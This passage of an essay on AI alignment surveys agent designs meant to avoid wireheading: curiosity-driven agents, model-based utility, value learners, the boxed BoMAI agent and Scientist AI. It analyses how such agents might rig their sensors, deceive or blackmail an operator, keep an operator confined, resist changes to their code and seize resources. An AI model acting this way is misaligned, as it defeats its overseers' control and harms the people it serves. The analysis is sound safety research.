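Even the comparison with rocks depends on a human sense of what is interesting. Suppose each of an agent's hypotheses specifies the position of every grain of sand in a Martian desert. Locating a grain then reduces the agent's uncertainty, and the agent values a bit learned from sand as much as a bit learned from a poem. Because there are so many grains, it might survey deserts for a very long time, though most people would consider the results worthless.

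The designer could avoid this by writing hypotheses that give only the odds of where each grain lies. The agent would then learn nothing from finding a grain, just as it would learn nothing from a coin toss whose odds it already knew. But the same approach could make human history worthless to the agent too. If all its hypotheses assign the same odds to what people will do next, watching them yields no information, however dramatic the events are. Musk wants an AI that would like to see how humanity turns out. The entropy-seeking agent of 2011 comes closer to wanting this, but it would prefer watching a screen of random static to watching people.

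Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would have a "superstimulus", something that scores highest under the definition but that people would find very boring. His example, random noise, satisfies the entropy seeker but not the information seeker. A desert of separately specified grains could be a superstimulus for the information seeker.

He also describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system because it can be certain of every fact about an empty one. This example doesn't apply to the information seeker either, because it values learning rather than having little left unknown, and it would learn nothing from an empty space.

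Alexander's other main objection is that nobody could choose which kind of curiosity the AI ends up with, so his argument does not depend on any single definition. Developers reward an AI for behavior that looks curious, but many different goals could produce that behavior during training. For example, an AI might explore ruins in Guatemala and the moons of Neptune while being curious only about things that already exist. Once it had enough power, it might forbid people to have children because their unpredictable lives would complicate its study of those things.

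### Curiosity is not truthfulness

Musk often uses "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" together, as though they described one property. *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a forum thread that reproduces the company's summary of a launch talk, adds the aim of minimizing the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a clip that circulated on X, in which he called curious AI and truth-seeking AI the safest kinds and then warned against teaching an AI to lie.

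Wanting to learn, having accurate beliefs and telling the truth are separate properties. A language model could answer every question correctly without any tendency to investigate. The information seeker does investigate, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but its utility function contains no rule about what it tells people. It chooses its statements, like its other actions, for the observations they are likely to bring. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment because the truth would change how they behave, and an information seeker would have the same reason to lie.

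Musk worries about lying mainly because it involves contradiction. He told Patel that an AI forced to say things it does not believe, or to accept incompatible axioms, could go insane and do terrible things. He cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was ordered to take the astronauts to a destination without telling them what was there, and so decided to deliver them dead. Consistent beliefs might prevent that kind of failure, but they would not give an AI a reason to care about the astronauts.

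Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had discovered new physics, so rigor in physics evidently does not ensure good values. Musk answered that a scientist trapped in such a system need not believe in it. That defends the scientists, but it does not show that finding the truth made anyone kinder.

They also disagreed about whether experiments could keep an AI honest. Musk called reality "the best verifier", since a rocket with a design error will blow up. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. He seems correct, because a working rocket shows that the AI understood rockets but reveals little about its intentions. Musk accepted that developers also need good ways to inspect an AI's reasoning and trace where it went wrong or tried to deceive.

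xAI's own chatbot, Grok, shows how hard it is to train even for truthful statements. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares take the episode as confirmation that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, and they add that training an AI to seek truth is not a way to make it care about truth. The episode is good evidence about how little control developers had over Grok's statements. It is not a test of Musk's main claim, because Grok was a chatbot answering users and not an agent that chose its actions in order to learn.

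Alexander would rather developers work on AI that follows orders, partly because an order is easier to take back than a built-in goal. If Musk told an obedient AI to be maximally curious and it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, whereas an AI designed to be curious would have no reason to obey.

For a later stage, Alexander suggested an AI guided by an idealized mixture of admired moral thinkers, including Martin Luther King and Mother Teresa. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten doubted that people with such different values would ever agree, even if they knew all the facts. That is a fair criticism of his alternative, but it isn't a reason to think a curious machine would be any safer.

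## Other ways to avoid the delusion box

Orseau suspected that knowledge might be the only worthwhile goal an agent cannot fake. If he was right, an agent will leave the delusion box alone only if its main goal is to learn. Later designs suggest other options. An agent could have goals about the world itself rather than its observations, pursue reward in a room where taking over the outside world gains it nothing, or have no goal at all.

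### Scoring the modelled world

Ring and Orseau's goal seeker accepts a picture of a bridge because its utility function looks only at the picture. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first infer a model of its environment and then score the state of the world in that model. If the agent has told the delusion box to show a bridge, the model takes this into account. The picture is then no evidence of a bridge, and the agent's utility does not rise. In symbols,

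$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where $q$ is the model the agent learned from its history $h$, $z$ is a possible hidden state of the world, and $u_q$ is the utility of that state. The history has to include the agent's actions. Without them, as Hibbard points out, the agent could not allow for having blocked its own view.

In one of his two examples, the hidden variable can be pictured as a lamp that is on or off. The environment sets the lamp at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. At each step, the agent predicts the lamp's next state and gets utility 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's sensor normally shows the lamp's state, but the agent can make the sensor show anything.

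An agent that watches the lamp wins three bets out of four for certain and the fourth half the time, so its average utility is

$$\frac{1+1+1+0.5}{4}=0.875$$

If it keeps the box switched on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off.

The agent must first learn that the lamp and the sensor reading are different things, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a separate utility function that makes it build a model. During training, the agent can fake the reading for a step or two. When it stops, the reading returns to its earlier value, so something outside the sensor must have stored that value. When training ends, the program searches the model for "the environment variable that is observed", finds the lamp, and switches to betting.

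If the program's search picked out the sensor reading instead of the lamp, the agent could fake the reading, bet on it and win every time. The delusion box would then raise its utility from 0.875 to 1. Hibbard accepts that such descriptions are assumptions about the world and may match nothing in the model, but he expects designers to be able to write ones that work for the physical world. His example is an agent that has utility 1 when John Smith is healthy, whose designers identify Smith by name, address, appearance and photographs. They would have to make sure that the description picked out Smith and not one of the photographs.

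The lamp example also makes the design look a little better than it is, because the agent cannot bet well without seeing the lamp. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on further observation. The same is true of the lamp for three steps out of four, since only the reading just after a random setting gives the agent new information. At the other steps, the agent would neither gain nor lose utility by using the box.

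With these assumptions, the designer can choose almost any goal. Hibbard's agent can also use simple kinds of model that an ordinary computer can learn, at least approximately, whereas AIXI's cannot be computed.

Hibbard's agent still has the usual instrumental drives. He proves that it won't change its utility function, provided it modifies itself only for a strict improvement and the environment cannot read or alter its program. He adds that it may seek more computing resources and a better view of the world. An agent whose utility depends on the real John Smith's health may even need more power than a reward agent with a delusion box, since it has to control his health and not just a signal.

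In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares his design to his reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would damage his health and relationships, which he cares about now. He also concedes that agents with inaccurate models will have "serious failures much simpler than wireheading". He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

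### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's approach requires the designer to write the utility function in advance, whereas Daniel Dewey's value learner, proposed in 2011, starts out uncertain about it. The LessWrong entry *value learning* describes an agent comparable to AIXI that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent chooses an action by scoring every possible future with the utility functions it would consider probable if that future came about.

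This lets the agent learn its goal from experience, but also gives it a reason to tamper with the evidence. If the agent can arrange to see signs that people want something easy, it can expect to conclude that this is its goal and to score well on it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

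*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a value learner whose evidence is an ordinary reward signal. In the paper's example, a chess agent is unsure whether its judge wants it to win. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. Suppose the agent plans to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report +1. It would take that reward as proof that the judge wanted it to lose, so it values the plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

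The general formula shows that this is no accident. The agent values an action $a$ at

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

Here $B$ is the value learner's prediction of the resulting state $s$ and the reward $r$ it will receive there, and $C$ is its belief about the true utility function $u$. A reward of $r$ in state $s$ rules out every utility function that gives $s$ any other value. The last sum therefore always equals $r$, and the value learner chooses the same actions as a reward agent.

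Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. It may take an action only if, in every state that could result,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$. The left side is the chance of receiving that reward. The right side is the chance that the state deserves it, according to the agent's current beliefs about utility. If the agent loses with an honest sensor, both sides give +1 a probability of 1/3, so the condition allows it to lose. If it fixes the sensor at +1, the left side rises to 1 while the right side stays at 1/3, so the condition forbids this. An honest loss is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

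The proof takes one step. By Bayes' rule, $C(u\mid s,r)$ is $C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)$ divided by $C(r\mid s)$. Under the condition, the $B(r\mid s)$ in front cancels that divisor, so

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)$$

On average, then, no permitted action shifts the agent's beliefs about what it should want. The value of an action reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which does not contain the reward. The agent still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like looking inside while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

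The condition is attractive because the designer never has to list the actions that count as tampering. The agent only has to compare two of its own predictions. Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward agent always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum. In most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

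A drawback of this condition is that the designer must ensure $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is accurate. In the toy world, knowing two states where the sensor was accurate was enough to work out a suitable $C$, but it is not clear how to do the same with infinitely many utility functions.

The condition is also very strict, because it forbids an action if even one possible state violates it. A universal agent gives some small probability to almost anything, including that moving its arm will jam the sensor, so the condition, taken literally, might forbid every action. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists and ask whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average.

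Some forms of tampering are still allowed. In the neutral position, the agent could fix its sensor at 0, since both utility functions predict 0 there. If it considered the two functions equally likely, it could also swap +1 and −1 after a loss and so learn the opposite of the truth. By the theorem, it has no motive to do this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that tampering takes deliberate effort and so rarely happens by accident. Their results cover only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

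Everitt and Hutter's agent still has goals about the world, so it has the same reasons as Hibbard's agent to gather resources and protect itself. But it judges the future by the beliefs it will have then, so it has no incentive to stop itself from learning. An agent that judged the future only by its current best guess about utility would have that incentive, because a later version with different beliefs would pursue a different goal. Dewey's value learner also uses its future beliefs this way, but has no restriction on its actions.

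### A reward agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) keep the reward and try to remove the agent's opportunity to hijack it. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types replies and rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in its current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

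BoMAI could seize power in the outside world only if the operator left the room and acted on its behalf. By then, it would already have all the reward it cares about, so it would gain nothing from the plan. The usual argument that a reward maximizer will seek power therefore fails here. But BoMAI is still a reward agent and would use a delusion box if it found one inside the room. Cohen and colleagues have to assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and they run BoMAI on an operating system whose correctness they can prove.

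Outside plans have to be useless, and BoMAI has to believe that they are. Suppose it suspects that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which an accomplice could change after the episode. If nobody has ever changed a stored reward, this hypothesis fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give BoMAI a prior that penalizes memory use. A hypothesis's weight is multiplied by a factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory it needs to predict what happens during an episode. If $\beta$ is 1/2, needing 20 extra cells divides the weight by about a million. Memory used between episodes is not penalized. The least penalized way to model the world should then be to simulate only the room while the door is shut and to catch up on outside events afterwards. BoMAI plans with its single most probable hypothesis rather than the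 whole mixture, so a dangerous hypothesis can influence its plans only if it is the most probable one.

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during that episode. They prove that the probability of BoMAI using only benign hypotheses from some episode onward approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The second assumption sounds reasonable but is hard to check. They support it with the observation that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which they present as only a proof of concept.

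The theorem also does not establish what BoMAI does in its early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

As with Mentee, a mentor does the exploring. This mentor is a person separate from the operator and takes over for a whole episode with probability

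$$p=\min\{1,\;\eta\,G\}$$

where $G$ is the expected information gain and $\eta$ is a number the designer chooses. When $p$ is below 1, BoMAI expects to gain at least $pG$ from the episode, which equals $p^2/\eta$. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes must be finite. BoMAI has the same two guarantees as Mentee, a vanishing need for the mentor and, in the limit, at least the mentor's reward. Both assume that the mentor's way of acting is also among the hypotheses.

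The operator is the weak point because they enter BoMAI's reward, and BoMAI can raise it by influencing them. If the task is to solve a problem, BoMAI needs a solution that convinces the operator, and being correct helps only to the extent that the operator can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues accept this but do not consider such deception dangerous, because people could discover the fault later, learn from it, and send in a better-informed team to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

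That seems too relaxed if the solution is a drug or machine that someone outside will use, because BoMAI would have no incentive either to poison anyone or to avoid doing so.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This is a good answer if the operator recognizes the threat, but it helps less if the operator has come to believe that a harmful act would be useful.

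The rule about the door also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator inside. With 50 steps left and an expected reward of 0.9 at each, it would lose an expected total reward of 45 if the operator opened the door. A time limit eventually ends every episode. Cohen and colleagues say that any power BoMAI seeks will stay within the room, which protects the rest of the world better than it protects the operator.

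### A predictor without a goal

The last proposal is a system without a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI. Its world model proposes theories that explain the data and weights them much as AIXI weights its hypotheses. Its inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. The system resembles AIXI with the planning removed.

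Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent must have intelligence, the means to affect the world, and a goal to be dangerous. Scientist AI is supposed to have only intelligence in full. It can affect the world only by reporting probabilities. Its training has one correct solution for each question, so a fully trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer because of the effects it would have.

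The Scientist AI proposal also separates what people say from what is true. If the training data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system should learn that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate how likely it is to be true. A language model trained to continue human text may pick up human drives. Scientist AI should instead treat a person's stated goals as facts about that person.

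A system that only makes predictions has no reason to use a delusion box, because it does not prefer any observation to another. Its answers could still change the world, as when a forecast influences an election. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence.

Scientist AI's designers concede that a user could turn it into an agent. A simple program could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. If the goal were to receive reward, the program would end up using a delusion box. As a safeguard, they propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to estimate the risk of harm from each answer and block the answer if the risk is too high.

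Scientist AI is most like a knowledge-seeking agent when it chooses experiments. Bengio and colleagues say that its predictions can be turned into experimental designs without a goal-seeking agent. This is plausible, because an experiment's expected information gain depends only on what each theory predicts and how probable the theory is. Scientist AI could rank experiments and let a researcher pick one. But a program that always ran the top-ranked experiment would be an information-seeking agent, and like the knowledge seeker, it would ignore whatever the experiment destroyed. If it ranked only single experiments and not long plans, it would at least have little reason to gather equipment first.

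A risk limit would change some of an information seeker's choices. Suppose one experiment is expected to yield 5 bits of information with a 4 percent chance of serious harm, and another is expected to yield 2 bits with a 0.1 percent chance. A pure information seeker would choose the first, but a risk limit of 1 percent would allow only the second.

The limit works best when the theories disagree. If two equally good theories differ on whether a new virus can infect people, Scientist AI reports a 50 percent risk rather than settling on one theory. Exposing volunteers would yield one bit of information, but the second copy would block the experiment. With a limit of 1 percent, a permitted experiment can reveal, on average, at most about 0.08 bits about whether it is harmful. Researchers would first have to find a safer way to answer the question, as careful researchers already do.

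The main advance in 2026 was a formal safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and never on what happened after someone used a prediction. It then proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the safety check.

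They argue that one wrong answer would rarely be enough to get a harmful plan past the check. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and training does not favor them. As a rough illustration, if a disaster needed 20 independent underestimates, each with a 1 in 10 chance of occurring by accident, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases.

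That figure depends on the errors being independent, which they might not be. One false belief about how a toxin works could produce all 20 underestimates. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee, along with honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They define safety by the standard of an ideal reasoner with the same data. Even a perfect predictor will miss a hazard if the data give no hint of it.

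The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit behind the project, announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and test the main components at scale. In September, *AI Safety* (2026) gave Scientist AI a supervisory role in a larger system, where it makes other agents safer without replacing them. For instance, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operating controls would apply to both the agent and the predictor.

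The table compares these designs with the agents that want knowledge or survival for its own sake.

| Design | Would it use a delusion box? | Usefulness to people | Remaining drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking agent | Not while it has more to learn from the world | Makes discoveries, but nobody can assign it a task | Equipment, energy, self-protection and destructive experiments |
| Survival agent | Rarely, because it needs true information about threats | Very little | Resources, and stopping anyone who would change its code |
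| Model-based utility | No, if its goal refers to the right part of its model | High, if the designer can describe the goal | Resources, better sensors and protection of its goal |
| Value learner with no restriction on its actions | Yes, to make an easy goal look like the true one | Low once it tampers with its evidence | Resources, and control over its evidence |
| Value learner with the consistency condition | It has no motive to | High, because people can teach it with rewards | Resources and self-protection |
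| BoMAI | Yes, if it found one in the room | Answers questions as well as the operator can judge the answers | Influence over the operator, and keeping the door shut |
| Scientist AI | No | Makes predictions, suggests experiments and checks other systems | None by design, but a user can add a goal |
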